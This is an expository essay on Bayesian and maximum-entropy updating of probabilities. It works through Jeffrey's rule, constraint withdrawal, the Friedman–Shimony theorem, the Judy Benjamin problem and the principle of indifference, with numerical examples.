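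The order of updating also matters when two pieces of evidence concern the same groups. If one witness leads us to put left-handedness at 0.8 and another leads us to put it at 0.6, Jeffrey's rule gives whichever value came last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) contrasts this with "virtual evidence", where the input is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the thief is left-handed than if not. Starting from even odds, ratios of 4 and 1.5 give odds of 6 to 1 in either order, a probability of 0.857. A likelihood ratio measures one witness's contribution, whereas Jeffrey's 0.6 is supposed to be the final opinion after hearing everyone. *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (Wagner, 2021) reports a subtle error in Jeffrey's published recipe for making successive updates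 commute. Jeffrey later corrected the error but never discussed it in print.

### Keeping or replacing the earlier constraint

Minimum relative entropy allows every distribution that satisfies the current constraint, including those that violate an earlier one, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the earlier constraint still holds. In *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, Giffin and Caticha (2007) recommend updating in sequence, starting from the current distribution, if the new information makes the old constraint obsolete. If the old constraint remains valid, they recommend imposing both together, in which case starting from the original distribution or the current one gives the same result.

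In the weather example, the answer depends on where the numbers came from. If the 0.5 for rain comes from a revised forecast, issued because a storm has weakened, then the earlier 0.5 for rain and wind may be out of date and 0.375 is a reasonable answer. If both numbers come from the same forecast, read out one after the other, then 0.375 is a mistake.

Their example is a factory whose loaded dice land on 2 twice as often as on 5, on average across all its dice. Someone buys one die and tosses it repeatedly. Because the average describes the factory's dice as a whole, the tosses should gradually override it, and the buyer should update on the average first and then on the tosses. In their second version, an engineer tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the factory's whole output. The average still describes what the engineer is studying, so they recommend imposing it together with the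 toss results.

A simpler version with coins shows how much this can matter. Say a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely, and the factory's average is 0.5. One toss lands heads. Applying the average first and then the toss changes the probabilities of the three possibilities to 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the expected chance of heads rises to 0.62. Imposing both together multiplies each of these probabilities by a further factor that holds the average at 0.5, which gives 0.308, 0.385 and 0.308. This joint answer is a little strange because the middle possibility has gained, even though a fair coin and an even mixture of the two biased ones predict heads equally well, so a single head should not favour either. Giffin and Caticha would reply that the joint update answers a different question with different information. That is true, but it leaves the user with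 a lot to get right before starting the calculation.

Successive observations don't raise this difficulty. Bayesian updating on them gives the same result in any order because, as Giffin and Caticha note, two tosses are two separate variables, and the second can't undo the first.

Toda's claim that every route to a conclusion gives the same result depends on the same condition. His argument uses a theorem that the relative entropy from start to finish equals the sum over the steps. In the weather example, the relative entropy is 0.21 bits for the step from the uniform distribution to the first constraint and 0.29 bits for the step from there to the joint answer, which add up to the 0.5 bits of the direct route. If the second step drops the first constraint, the steps are 0.21 and 0.085 bits, but the direct route to the same end point is only 0.094 bits. The theorem holds when later information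 adds to earlier information, but not when it replaces it.

### Withdrawing a constraint

Sometimes a constraint turns out to be wrong, as when a witness retracts a statement or a forecaster admits misreading a chart. Caticha counts as information whatever a reasoner accepts, true or not, so his account has to allow for such errors.

The current distribution isn't enough to determine what happens when a constraint is withdrawn, because different evidence can lead to the same distribution. Suppose two people both assign probabilities of (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25) to rain with wind, rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither. The first accepted two constraints, a probability of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for rain with wind. The second learned for certain that it never rains without wind, which gave (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3), and then accepted a probability of 0.5 for rain with wind. If both withdraw the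 constraint on rain with wind, the first keeps only the constraint on rain and goes back to 0.25 for each outcome, while the second goes back to (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3).

A further update also cannot undo the constraint. Suppose someone imposes the two weather constraints in sequence, reaches (0.375, 0.125, 0.25, 0.25), and then tries to cancel the first by resetting the probability of rain and wind to its original 0.25. Jeffrey's rule gives (0.25, 0.15, 0.3, 0.3), with rain at 0.4, whereas maximizing entropy under the remaining constraint gives the uniform distribution. The rule multiplies old probabilities, so no later update can restore an outcome once its probability is zero.

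The reliable procedure is to keep the starting distribution and the list of constraints, cross out the one that failed, and solve again with the rest. If some constraints had replaced others, the list must record that too, because withdrawing the replacement may bring the older one back into force. Voorbraak gives similar advice for information that arrives late. Suppose a detective in the assassins case has already conditioned on an alibi, and then reads a report on how Big Boss chooses his killers. The report is about the situation before the murder, so the detective should add it to the original beliefs and then condition on the alibi again. (Voorbraak makes the point for sets of distributions, where adding a constraint and conditioning are separate operations.)

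Adding a constraint can also leave the maximum-entropy distribution unchanged but affect later updates. Suppose one person has good evidence that the probability of rain is 0.5, and another has never thought about it. Both assign 0.25 to each of four combinations: rain and wind, rain only, wind only, and neither. Both then learn that the probability of rain and wind together is 0.5. The first should now assign (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25) and the second (0.5, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). The results differ because only the first has evidence that keeps the probability of rain at 0.5. The original distribution doesn't show whether a probability came from evidence or from the maximum-entropy rule, which is a practical drawback of leaving ignorance out of it.

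### What learning does to entropy

Adding constraints to a uniform starting distribution never raises entropy, because each one leaves a smaller set of distributions to maximize over. In the weather example, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.79 and then to 1.5. But if the second constraint replaces the first, entropy rises from 1.79 to 1.91, so learning something doesn't always lower it. Withdrawing a constraint can raise entropy or leave it unchanged.

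Conditioning from a distribution that isn't uniform can also raise entropy. When the detective cleared a main suspect rated at 0.9, the entropy rose from 0.57 bits to 1. Before the investigation, though, the detective expects entropy to fall. With probability 0.9 the main suspect did it and the entropy will fall to zero, and with probability 0.1 it will rise to 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 0.1 bits. The expected fall of 0.47 bits is the entropy of the question "was it the main suspect?".

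But the rule that entropy does not rise on average applies to an average taken with the detective's own probabilities. If suspects who look this guilty are in fact usually innocent, the detective's entropy will usually rise.

Relative entropy better measures how much the news changed the probabilities. For conditioning, it equals log2(1/P(B)), where P(B) is the old probability of the event learned. Confirming the main suspect's guilt gives only 0.15 bits, while clearing him, the less expected result, gives 3.32. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.47 bits, the same as the expected reduction in entropy. For a single result, however, the two measures can have opposite signs, because relative entropy is never negative but entropy can rise.

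Voorbraak associates conditioning mainly with reducing uncertainty because, unless uncertainty is already minimal, there is always some event that would reduce it if learned. But the detective may learn a different event, which need not reduce uncertainty.

### Events with probability zero

Conditioning divides by the old probability of the event, so it fails when that probability is zero, as it is for any exact value of a continuous quantity. Minimum relative entropy fails too, because any distribution concentrated on such an event has infinite relative entropy to the old one. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, avoid this by requiring only that the expected squared distance from the event be small. They find the minimum relative entropy solution, then let the permitted distance shrink to zero. For events with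 positive probability, the limit is the ordinary conditional distribution.

The result depends on how we choose to measure distance. Suppose an object lies somewhere on the globe, with equal probability for equal areas, and we learn which meridian it is on. If we measure distance from the meridian in kilometres, a strip of constant width around it covers all latitudes equally. The probability that the object lies within 30 degrees of the equator is then 1/3, because 60 of the 180 degrees of latitude are in that range. If we measure in degrees of longitude, the strip narrows towards the poles and the probability is 1/2. This is a form of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, and both answers are consistent with the laws of probability.

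Trésor and Lukashchuk argue that the right distance is the one that describes the measuring instrument's errors. They tested this in simulations of an object's orientation, with 2,000 trials at each noise level. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time when the analysis used the instrument's own geometry, but could be miscalibrated when it used another. As they say, their method makes the choice of geometry explicit but does not remove it. Someone who knows only that the object is on the meridian, and not how this was found out, still has no basis for choosing between 1/3 and 1/2.

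## Does maximum entropy agree with Bayesian conditioning?

Caticha treats both maximum entropy and Bayes' rule as special cases of minimum relative entropy. When a constraint makes an event certain, maximum entropy agrees exactly with conditioning. In *Entropy and Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld (1986) proved a limited version of this agreement, for a Bayesian who starts from a uniform distribution and learns only that particular events are true or false. He reported that he could not extend the result to other constraints, such as averages and odds.

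### A mean is not an event

An event is a set of outcomes. For one roll of a six-sided die, "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}, but no set of faces means "the die has a mean score of 5". The set {5} doesn't mean this, because a die with a mean of 3.5 can land on 5 and a die with a mean of 5 can land on 6. Conditioning on an event rules out the faces outside it, and a mean of 5 rules out no faces.

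Maximum entropy avoids this problem because its constraints apply to distributions rather than outcomes. A Bayesian must first enlarge the frame so that each entry describes more than one roll, in enough detail that "the mean is 5" is true of some entries and false of others. There are many ways to do this, and they don't all give the same answer.

### Long sequences of rolls

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed one such enlargement in 1985. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, describes it using a die. A sequence of N rolls replaces the single roll, and someone who knows nothing about the die gives each of the 6^N possible sequences the same probability. They then rule out every sequence whose average isn't 5, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculate how likely each face is at a given place in the sequence, such as the first.

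With two rolls, the sequences that average 5 are 4-6, 5-5 and 6-4, so the first roll is 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/3 each. With three rolls there are ten such sequences, and four of them start with a 6. Counting in the same way for longer sequences gives these probabilities:

| Rolls | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Face 5 | Face 6 | Chance of averaging exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
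| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 | 0.0014 |
| Limit | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 | 0 |

The bottom row is the maximum-entropy distribution for a mean of 5 because nearly all long sequences that average 5 have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones. Nuclear TALENT illustrates this counting argument with monkeys.

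So conditioning reproduces maximum entropy here, but two details matter later. First, an average near 5 becomes extremely improbable as the number of rolls grows. For 100 rolls, the chance of an average of 5 or more is below one in 10^18, and in the limit it is zero, so one has to condition on an average within a small margin of 5 and then shrink the margin. Second, the result concerns a roll that is part of the average. If all sequences are equally likely, the rolls are independent, so learning that two rolls averaged 5 leaves the probability of each face on a third roll at 1/6.

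### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what follows if conditioning on a mean always gives the maximum-entropy answer, whatever the larger space. Their proof assumed that one of the possible values equals the overall average, which isn't true of an ordinary die because no face has 3.5 spots. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removed that assumption with a convexity argument that, for the die, needs only three faces.

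Suppose a person gives each face probability 1/6 and may later learn the die's mean. If conditioning agrees with maximum entropy, then after the news the probability of face i is

P(i) = r^i / S, where S = r + r² + … + r⁶.

Each possible mean has its own r, and r = 1 corresponds to a mean of 3.5. Before learning the mean, the person has a probability distribution over its possible values, and so over r. By the law of total probability, the current probability of each face must equal the average of its probabilities after learning each possible mean, weighted by how likely that mean is. The average of r^i / S must therefore be 1/6 for every face i.

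Now take the quantity P(1) + P(3) − 2 P(2). At present it is 1/6 + 1/6 − 2/6 = 0. After the news it is

(r + r³ − 2r²) / S = r (1 − r)² / S,

which is positive for every r except r = 1, where it is zero. A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. So r = 1 with probability 1, and the person must be sure in advance that the mean will turn out to be 3.5.

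This is because r^i is exponential in i and curves upwards, so its value at a midpoint is below the average of its values at the endpoints. Shimony's proof uses this property for any three distinct values.

For example, suppose someone thinks the mean is either 2 or 5, with equal probability. Maximum entropy gives the distribution in the last row of the table for a mean of 5, and the same numbers in reverse order for a mean of 2. The average of the two distributions is 0.249, 0.147, 0.104, 0.104, 0.147 and 0.249. Anyone who intends to update by maximum entropy should already hold these probabilities, not 1/6 for each face.

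Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, made the same objection using the middle values. Faces 3 and 4 of the die together start with probability 1/3. This falls to 0.208 if the mean is 5 or 2, and by some amount for every mean except 3.5. A Bayesian who knows that learning the mean can never raise this probability should conclude that 1/3 was too high to begin with.

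### Is it reasonable to be certain of 3.5?

Defenders of maximum entropy answered quickly. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no inconsistency. They argued that, for a die, "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to choose one face over another" produce the same distribution because they "say the same thing". If so, being certain that the expected value is 3.5 just means having no reason to prefer any face.

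Friedman replied that this assumes what is in question, since the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy. Someone who has measured the average and found 3.5 has positive information that someone who knows only that there are six faces lacks. He also said that his objection was to the probability of the middle value being able to move in only one direction, not to the shared distribution.

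Gage and Hestenes, two other defenders, computed the expected value under the uniform distribution, got the equivalent of 3.5, and inferred that this value had probability 1. Friedman objected that an expected value of 3.5 follows from the person's present probabilities, but those are tentative, and nobody can be sure that evidence won't change them. He also considered a weaker reading of the news, under which it only places the mean somewhere in a range. The same argument applies, because maximum entropy then picks the point in the range nearest to 3.5. Maximum entropy avoids the argument only if the person is certain that the range will include 3.5, and in that case the news never changes the probabilities.

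The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the certainty and argued that it does no harm. His theorem, as Shimony describes it, covers data that don't link one trial to another. For such data, maximum entropy over sequences gives probability 1 to a long-run average of 3.5. Hobson regarded this as the best inductive prediction available from the data, which "may turn out to be experimentally wrong". If someone learns that the die has a weight near one face, they have new data, and the old prediction no longer applies.

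Shimony answered by considering a physical die, whose centre of mass must be somewhere inside the cube. If it lies off-centre, the die favours the face on the opposite side, and its long-run average will usually differ from 3.5. Being certain that the average is 3.5 therefore means assigning probability zero to nearly every position of the centre of mass. Someone who knows only that the die is a cube with numbered faces has no grounds for doing so, and a method meant to represent ignorance especially should not allow it.

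Hobson could still say that repeated rolls of one die are linked trials, so his theorem doesn't cover them. But Shimony saw a problem even when the data contain no information about a link. To reach certainty from such data, one has to treat that lack of information as near-proof that there is no link.

This is the same default that gave 7 per cent for blonde, left-handed Scandinavians, now applied to successive rolls. It may be a sensible starting guess for two traits, but it prevents learning about an unknown die. If every sequence of rolls is equally likely, the probability of a six on the next roll is still 1/6 after a thousand sixes in a row. Shimony points out that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already rejected this way of assigning probabilities as a tool for inductive reasoning. Shimony and Friedman seem clearly right on this point. Friedman observed that if the early trials strongly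 favour some outcomes, later ones probably will too, so trials can't be independent for someone who doesn't know the chances.

### Knowing that the mean matters

Caticha (2012) replies in *Entropic Inference* that the two ways of describing ignorance do give different answers, but that they describe different states of mind. He uses the example of a die with three faces. If nothing is known about the die, maximum entropy assigns 1/3 to each face.

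One could instead argue that the mean must have some value m, take the maximum-entropy distribution for each m, and average over m. With m spread evenly between 1 and 3, this gives faces 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. The result favors 1 and 3 over 2, even though we seem to have started from complete ignorance.

Caticha attributes the mistake to the choice of the mean. If we relabel the faces so that 1 counts as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, averaging over the unknown mean of the new labels produces a bias against face 1. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to treat its faces differently or to prefer one labelling. Anyone who averages over the mean of the ordinary labels has assumed that this particular mean is what matters about the die.

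He sorts constraints by two questions: whether the quantity is relevant to the problem, and whether its expected value is known.

- Type A: relevant, with a known value.
- Type B: relevant, with an unknown value. He thinks this is the most common situation in physics. A gas in thermal equilibrium has a temperature, so its expected energy matters even if nobody has measured it.
- Type C: a known value, with no assurance that the quantity is relevant.
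- Type D: neither. Such a "constraint" contains no information, and one should ignore it.

On this account, the paradox comes from treating a type D constraint as type B. Someone in complete ignorance should assign 1/3 to each face, and someone who knows that the mean matters should assign something like 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38.

This removes the contradiction, but learning only that the mean is the relevant quantity, and not its value, now lowers the probability of the middle face. That may be right for a physicist who knows that a system is in equilibrium. It seems odd for someone who expects a friend to report the mean tomorrow and has no theory about why the friend chose to report it. When the friend reports the mean, the constraint is of type C, and Caticha says there is "absolutely no guarantee" that the predictions in such cases will be any good.

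### Harmless, or a problem for everyone?

According to Yu, Seidenfeld used the theorem against Skyrms. Skyrms's sequences make conditioning agree with maximum entropy, but only in a degenerate model that gives probability 1 to an average of 3.5 before any evidence arrives. Seidenfeld concluded that maximum entropy isn't an extension of conditioning.

Yu defends Skyrms with a dilemma. The theorem describes either a harmless feature of Skyrms's space or a problem for every way of enlarging the space. If it is a problem for all of them, conditioning can't handle information such as a mean.

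This is arguably harmless, because probability 1 in an infinite space isn't absolute certainty. Sequences of rolls that average 5 together have probability zero, but they are still in the space, and someone who learns that the mean is 5 can condition on them by taking the limit as the margin around 5 shrinks. Yu adds that a person who gives probability 1/6 to each face ought to find heavily biased sequences improbable.

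This shows that the person can respond to an announcement of the mean, but it shows little about what they should believe before the announcement. They would have to give odds of more than 10^18 to 1 against an average of 5 or above in 100 rolls of a die they have never examined. They also cannot learn the mean by rolling the die, for the reason Friedman gave. The concentration on 3.5 is harmless for someone who has good reason to think that the die is fair and the rolls independent, but that person has a good deal of information.

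On the other half of the dilemma, Yu correctly argues that the starting probabilities of the faces, the updating rule, and the prior distribution over possible evidence constrain one another, so once any two are fixed, the third can no longer be chosen freely. Yu then holds that a distribution concentrated on one point is the same kind of constraint as those that other rules impose.

One of Yu's own examples allows a test. The enlarged space contains every possible distribution over the six faces instead of sequences, and regions of equal volume are equally likely. Each face still starts with probability 1/6. A mean of 5 is now an event, the set of distributions whose mean is 5.

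The calculation is short. Six independent quantities e1 to e6, each following the standard exponential distribution, give a random distribution of this kind when one divides them by their sum. The mean is at least 5 when e6 is at least 4e1 + 3e2 + 2e3 + e4, and the chance of that is 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/120. When the mean is exactly 5, e1 to e5 average 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which makes e6 average 2.717 and the total 5. Dividing by 5 gives the new probabilities:

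| Enlarged space | Chance of a mean of 5 or more | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Face 5 | Face 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless sequences of rolls | 0 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| All distributions over the faces | 0.0083 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |

On the space of distributions, a Bayesian can start from the same even probabilities and condition on the mean without having to be certain of anything. The Bayesian can also learn from rolls, since one 6 raises the probability of another from 1/6 to 2/7. So the Friedman–Shimony result applies only to extensions that agree with maximum entropy. Yu worries that other approaches would need a separate, ad hoc formula for each kind of evidence, such as means or variances, but conditioning handles both in this space.

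A Bayesian still has to choose an extension. The evidence supports neither "all sequences equally likely" nor "all distributions equally likely", and switching from the first to the second raises the probability of a 6 from 0.478 to 0.543. Yu is right that a Bayesian can't avoid this choice by criticizing maximum entropy.

The two methods differ partly because the same sentence can be read in two ways. A commenter on the forum thread *putting in the numbers* makes this point about the statement that a three-outcome die has an expected roll of 5/2. The Bayesian in that discussion assumed that the die has physical weights and read the statement as a fact about them. The commenter adds that maximum entropy gives the same answer given the same information. This fits Caticha's account of special cases, in which minimum relative entropy reduces to conditioning because the frame includes the weights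 and the new information is therefore an event.

### How rolls become a constraint

In practice, people have a set of die rolls rather than a known mean, and they need a rule for turning the rolls into a constraint. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory, and that other ways of building constraints from the same data lead to very different probabilities.

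Maximum entropy is usually applied by setting the distribution's mean equal to the sample average, which can give absurd results with little data. If a die is rolled once and lands on 6, the sample average is 6. The only distribution with a mean of 6 puts all the probability on that face, so maximum entropy predicts a 6 on every future roll. A Bayesian who started with all distributions equally likely would give a 6 on the next roll a probability of 2/7.

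Caticha agrees that averages of data aren't expected values, but he blames the user for treating them as such, not the method. He points out that someone who knows the rolls also knows their squares, their cubes and every other function of them. Rolls of 4 and 6 have the same average as two rolls of 5, but their squares average 26, not 25. The data alone don't determine which averages to impose, so he thinks maximum entropy can't produce an answer until something else establishes which quantity matters. Even then, the best estimate of the expected value differs from the observed average by a term that depends on the prior and disappears only as the sample grows.

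According to Uffink, whether maximum entropy and conditioning conflict at all also depends crucially on the choice of rule. In Skyrms's example, all sequences of die rolls are equally likely before we learn that a set of rolls averaged 5. For one of those rolls, conditioning on the average gives a probability that approaches the maximum-entropy answer. For the next roll, conditioning leaves the probability of a 6 at 1/6, but maximum entropy gives 0.478 if the average is treated as a constraint on that roll.

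In *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, Porta Mana (2017) looks for ordinary Bayesian models whose predictions of the next roll come close to those of maximum entropy when there is a lot of data, and finds two.

The argument starts by assuming only that the order of a die's rolls is irrelevant, which statisticians call exchangeability. By a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a person who assumes this must reason as if the die had unknown long-run frequencies, with some prior distribution over them. Porta Mana uses a prior that weights each set of frequencies roughly by the exponential of L times its entropy, where L sets how strongly the prior favours even frequencies. (This is for a uniform reference distribution. In general, relative entropy replaces entropy.) The person then observes N rolls and learns only that their average is 5. If L is much larger than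 N, the prior outweighs the data and the prediction stays near 1/6 for each face. If N and L are both large and N is much larger than L, the prediction approaches the maximum-entropy distribution.

The Friedman–Shimony theorem bears on the choice of L. With L = 0 the prior is flat over all distributions, and with enough rolls the model predicts a 6 with probability 0.543. As L grows, this probability falls towards 0.478, but the prior also tightens around a mean of 3.5. At L = 100 the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.17, so a mean of 5 is nearly nine standard deviations out. The model therefore approaches maximum entropy only as its prior approaches the certainty that Friedman and Shimony objected to. Seidenfeld had proved that no exchangeable model exactly reproduces the maximum-entropy predictions when one treats dice data as Jaynes did. Porta Mana's result is compatible with that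 proof because it is an approximation.

The other model assumes sufficiency, meaning that the average of past rolls is all one needs for predicting the next. Another classical theorem then forces the person's beliefs to be a mixture of maximum-entropy distributions, one for each possible mean, and a long run of data narrows the mixture to one of them. This gives maximum entropy without a tight prior, but it has two drawbacks. By the Friedman–Shimony theorem, the starting probabilities can't be 1/6 for each face unless the person is certain that the mean is 3.5. (This is Caticha's type B in another form.) The model also discards everything except the average. After a million rolls that all landed on 5, it would still give a 6 a probability of about 0.478 and a 5 only 0.255. Porta Mana reasonably prefers the exchangeable model.

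### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a different example in 1981, based on the film *Private Benjamin*. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) quotes the story in full. Judy Benjamin's platoon is lost during war games. The area is divided into a friendly Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. Then, just before her radio goes dead, her headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

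Jeffrey's rule can't determine how likely it now is that she is in Blue territory, because the message gives only the proportions inside Red, not a new probability for Red. When van Fraassen asked his audiences, people overwhelmingly said that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2, since the message was only about what holds if she is in Red. The four probabilities would then be 0.375 and 0.125 in Red, and 0.25 and 0.25 in Blue.

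Minimum relative entropy gives something else. Let s be the new probability of Red. As in the theft example, relative entropy splits into a part for the groups and an average of the parts within them. The Blue half keeps its even split and contributes nothing. Changing the Red half from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4 costs

D = 1 − (0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.189 bits,

and this cost counts only to the extent that she is in Red. The total is

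s log2(2s) + (1 − s) log2(2(1 − s)) + sD.

Setting the derivative to zero gives s / (1 − s) = 2^(−D) = 0.877, so s = 0.467. The probability of Red falls from 0.5 to 0.467 and that of Blue rises to 0.533. Moving probability out of Red, the half where the change adds relative entropy, reduces the total to 0.0913 bits, compared with 0.0944 if Red stays at 0.5.

Any odds other than 1 to 1 make D positive, so a message giving such odds makes Judy more confident that she is in friendly Blue territory. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area made her "indulge in wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern ask what she should do if she knows that such a message is coming but not which odds it will contain. Under the entropy rule, she already knows that her probability of Blue will rise, so she should apparently raise it before hearing anything.

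This has the same structure as the theorem about the die. Seidenfeld's fourth result extends the Friedman–Shimony objection to this kind of news, a new odds ratio for two mutually exclusive events. If the probability of Blue can never go down, its present value equals the average of its future values only if Judy is certain that the odds will be 1 to 1.

The pattern also exposes Judy to a sure loss. Before the message, she would sell for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Blue. After hearing odds of 3 to 1, she would buy it back for $53.27. She loses $3.27 whether or not she is in Blue, and anyone who knew beforehand that she would hear uneven odds could have planned this.

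The popular answer, which keeps Blue at 1/2 for every possible message, has a problem of its own that van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters had said that if Judy is in Red territory, she is definitely in the Headquarters Company area. This means that she isn't in the Red Second Company area, which is an event on her map. Conditioning on it leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. Minimum relative entropy gives the same result, since D is then 1 bit and s is 1/3. The popular answer therefore contradicts conditioning in this extreme case, and van Fraassen took that as decisive against it.

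Grove and Halpern defend the popular answer by conditioning in a larger space. They read the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, not as an order to Judy to adjust her beliefs. Judy doesn't know headquarters' distribution over the four areas, so she treats all such distributions as equally likely, again by volume. She takes the message to mean that headquarters' probability for the Headquarters Company area, given Red, is within a small margin of 3/4. She trusts headquarters, so her own probabilities are the average of the ones she thinks it might have.

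Under this prior, the total probability that headquarters gives to Blue is independent of how it divides Red. Learning the division therefore leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2, whatever the odds. This holds even if headquarters reports being almost certain that Judy, if she is in Red, isn't in the Second Company area. Learning for a fact that she isn't in that area is different evidence, and it raises the probability of Blue to 2/3.

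The entropy rule is misleading in this setup. Every value between 0 and 1 for the division of Red is equally likely, and if headquarters' beliefs are accurate, lost soldiers are in Blue territory half of the time. A soldier who updates by minimum relative entropy would give Blue a probability of about 0.55, averaged over the possible messages.

But Grove and Halpern list five assumptions behind their answer, and several could be false. Headquarters might have been able to send other kinds of message, in which case its choice to talk about Red first could be informative. The uniform prior depends on how one describes the distributions, since a prior that is uniform over the probabilities is not uniform over their squares. They say the story doesn't settle how Judy should react. They conclude more generally that one has to work out where information came from before updating on it, and that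 a mechanical rule that avoids this work "probably does not exist".

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the entropy answer. As Yu describes it, the argument enlarges the space as Skyrms does. For example, many platoons might be dropped at random, each equally likely to land in any of the four areas, and a count might then find those in Red divided exactly 3 to 1. This split is less likely the more platoons there are in Red, with a chance of 25 per cent for four platoons, 11 per cent for eight and 5 per cent for twelve. Finding the split is therefore evidence that fewer platoons landed in Red, and as the total number of platoons grows, the share in Red tends to 0.467.

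So there is a sound Bayesian argument for 0.467, which makes "wishful thinking" a little unfair. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* also defends the entropy answer and argues that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. But the platoon story contains no count. In the count, a 3 to 1 split arises by chance among drops that really were even. A headquarters that gives odds of 3 to 1 for a single platoon more plausibly has some reason to favour one area, such as a landmark that Judy described over the radio, and that reason doesn't make Red as a whole less likely.

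## Does a uniform distribution express ignorance?

With no constraints, maximum entropy gives every outcome the same probability, so those probabilities depend on which outcomes are listed. This is why the two enlarged frames for the die with a mean of 5 gave different answers. The list also matters in much simpler cases, before we receive any information.

### Merging and splitting outcomes

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the old rule that someone with no reason to prefer any of several outcomes should believe each equally. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), Norton retells Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the three countries are equally likely, France has probability 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, there are two outcomes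 and France has probability 1/2, though we have learned nothing new about the man.

Perhaps three countries simply make a better list than two. To block this reply, Norton uses a version of the wine-and-water problem of Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician. A glass holds a mixture, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2, so swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem exactly as it was. Here are the probabilities for four ways of spreading belief evenly:

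| Quantity spread evenly | More wine than water | 1 to 1.5 parts water per part wine |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of water to wine | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Ratio of wine to water | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Logarithm of either ratio | 0.5 | 0.292 |
| Wine's share of the glass | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Nothing favours one ratio over the other, and uniform distributions over the two give contradictory answers. Norton concludes that we can't apply the principle of indifference to either, because no distribution that treats wine and water alike is uniform over a ratio. The distributions in the last two rows do treat them alike, but they give different values in the last column, and any number of other distributions also treat wine and water alike.

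Seidenfeld's second result is that the maximum-entropy solution depends in this way on the set of possibilities, even when it satisfies all the empirical constraints. Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, works through the example. An observer records which face of a die is on top, and whether its score is less than, equal to or greater than the total on the visible side faces. Only 14 combinations can occur. A 1 on top is always less than the total, so it appears in one combination, whereas a 6 appears in three. If the 14 are equally likely, a 1 has probability 1/14 and a 6 has 3/14.

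Paris replies that the list of 14 leaves out what we know about dice. Someone about to throw a 14-sided solid, with no other information, should give each side a probability of 1/14. That answer looks absurd for a die only because we remember its symmetry, which the 14 combinations hide. Making the same comparisons for every other way of numbering the faces would restore the symmetry and return the probability of a 1 to 1/6. In his view, critics leave out relevant knowledge and then use it to ridicule the result. He admits that he has no precise test of relevance, and asks what besides a gut feeling justifies ignoring facts about his dog.

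In *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, Grünwald (2013) interprets the maximum-entropy method as a game and distinguishes several ways of applying the resulting distribution. This avoids the dependence on representation in many cases, though not all.

Paris, who defends maximum entropy, and Norton, who attacks it, reach similar positions. Norton says that we can assign equal probabilities only if we know enough to identify the right partition. Paris says that the user must supply all the relevant information before applying maximum entropy. On either account, a uniform distribution over the faces of a die expresses knowledge of a symmetry.

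### The base measure of a continuous quantity

A continuous quantity has no list of outcomes to count. If we replace the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral, −∫ p log2 p, the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the width of its range. The ratio of water to wine has a range 1.5 wide, which gives 0.585 bits. Written as a percentage, the same ratio has a range 150 wide, which gives 7.23 bits. Wine's share of the glass runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and a uniform distribution over that range has an entropy of −1.585 bits, which can't be an amount of missing information because it is negative.

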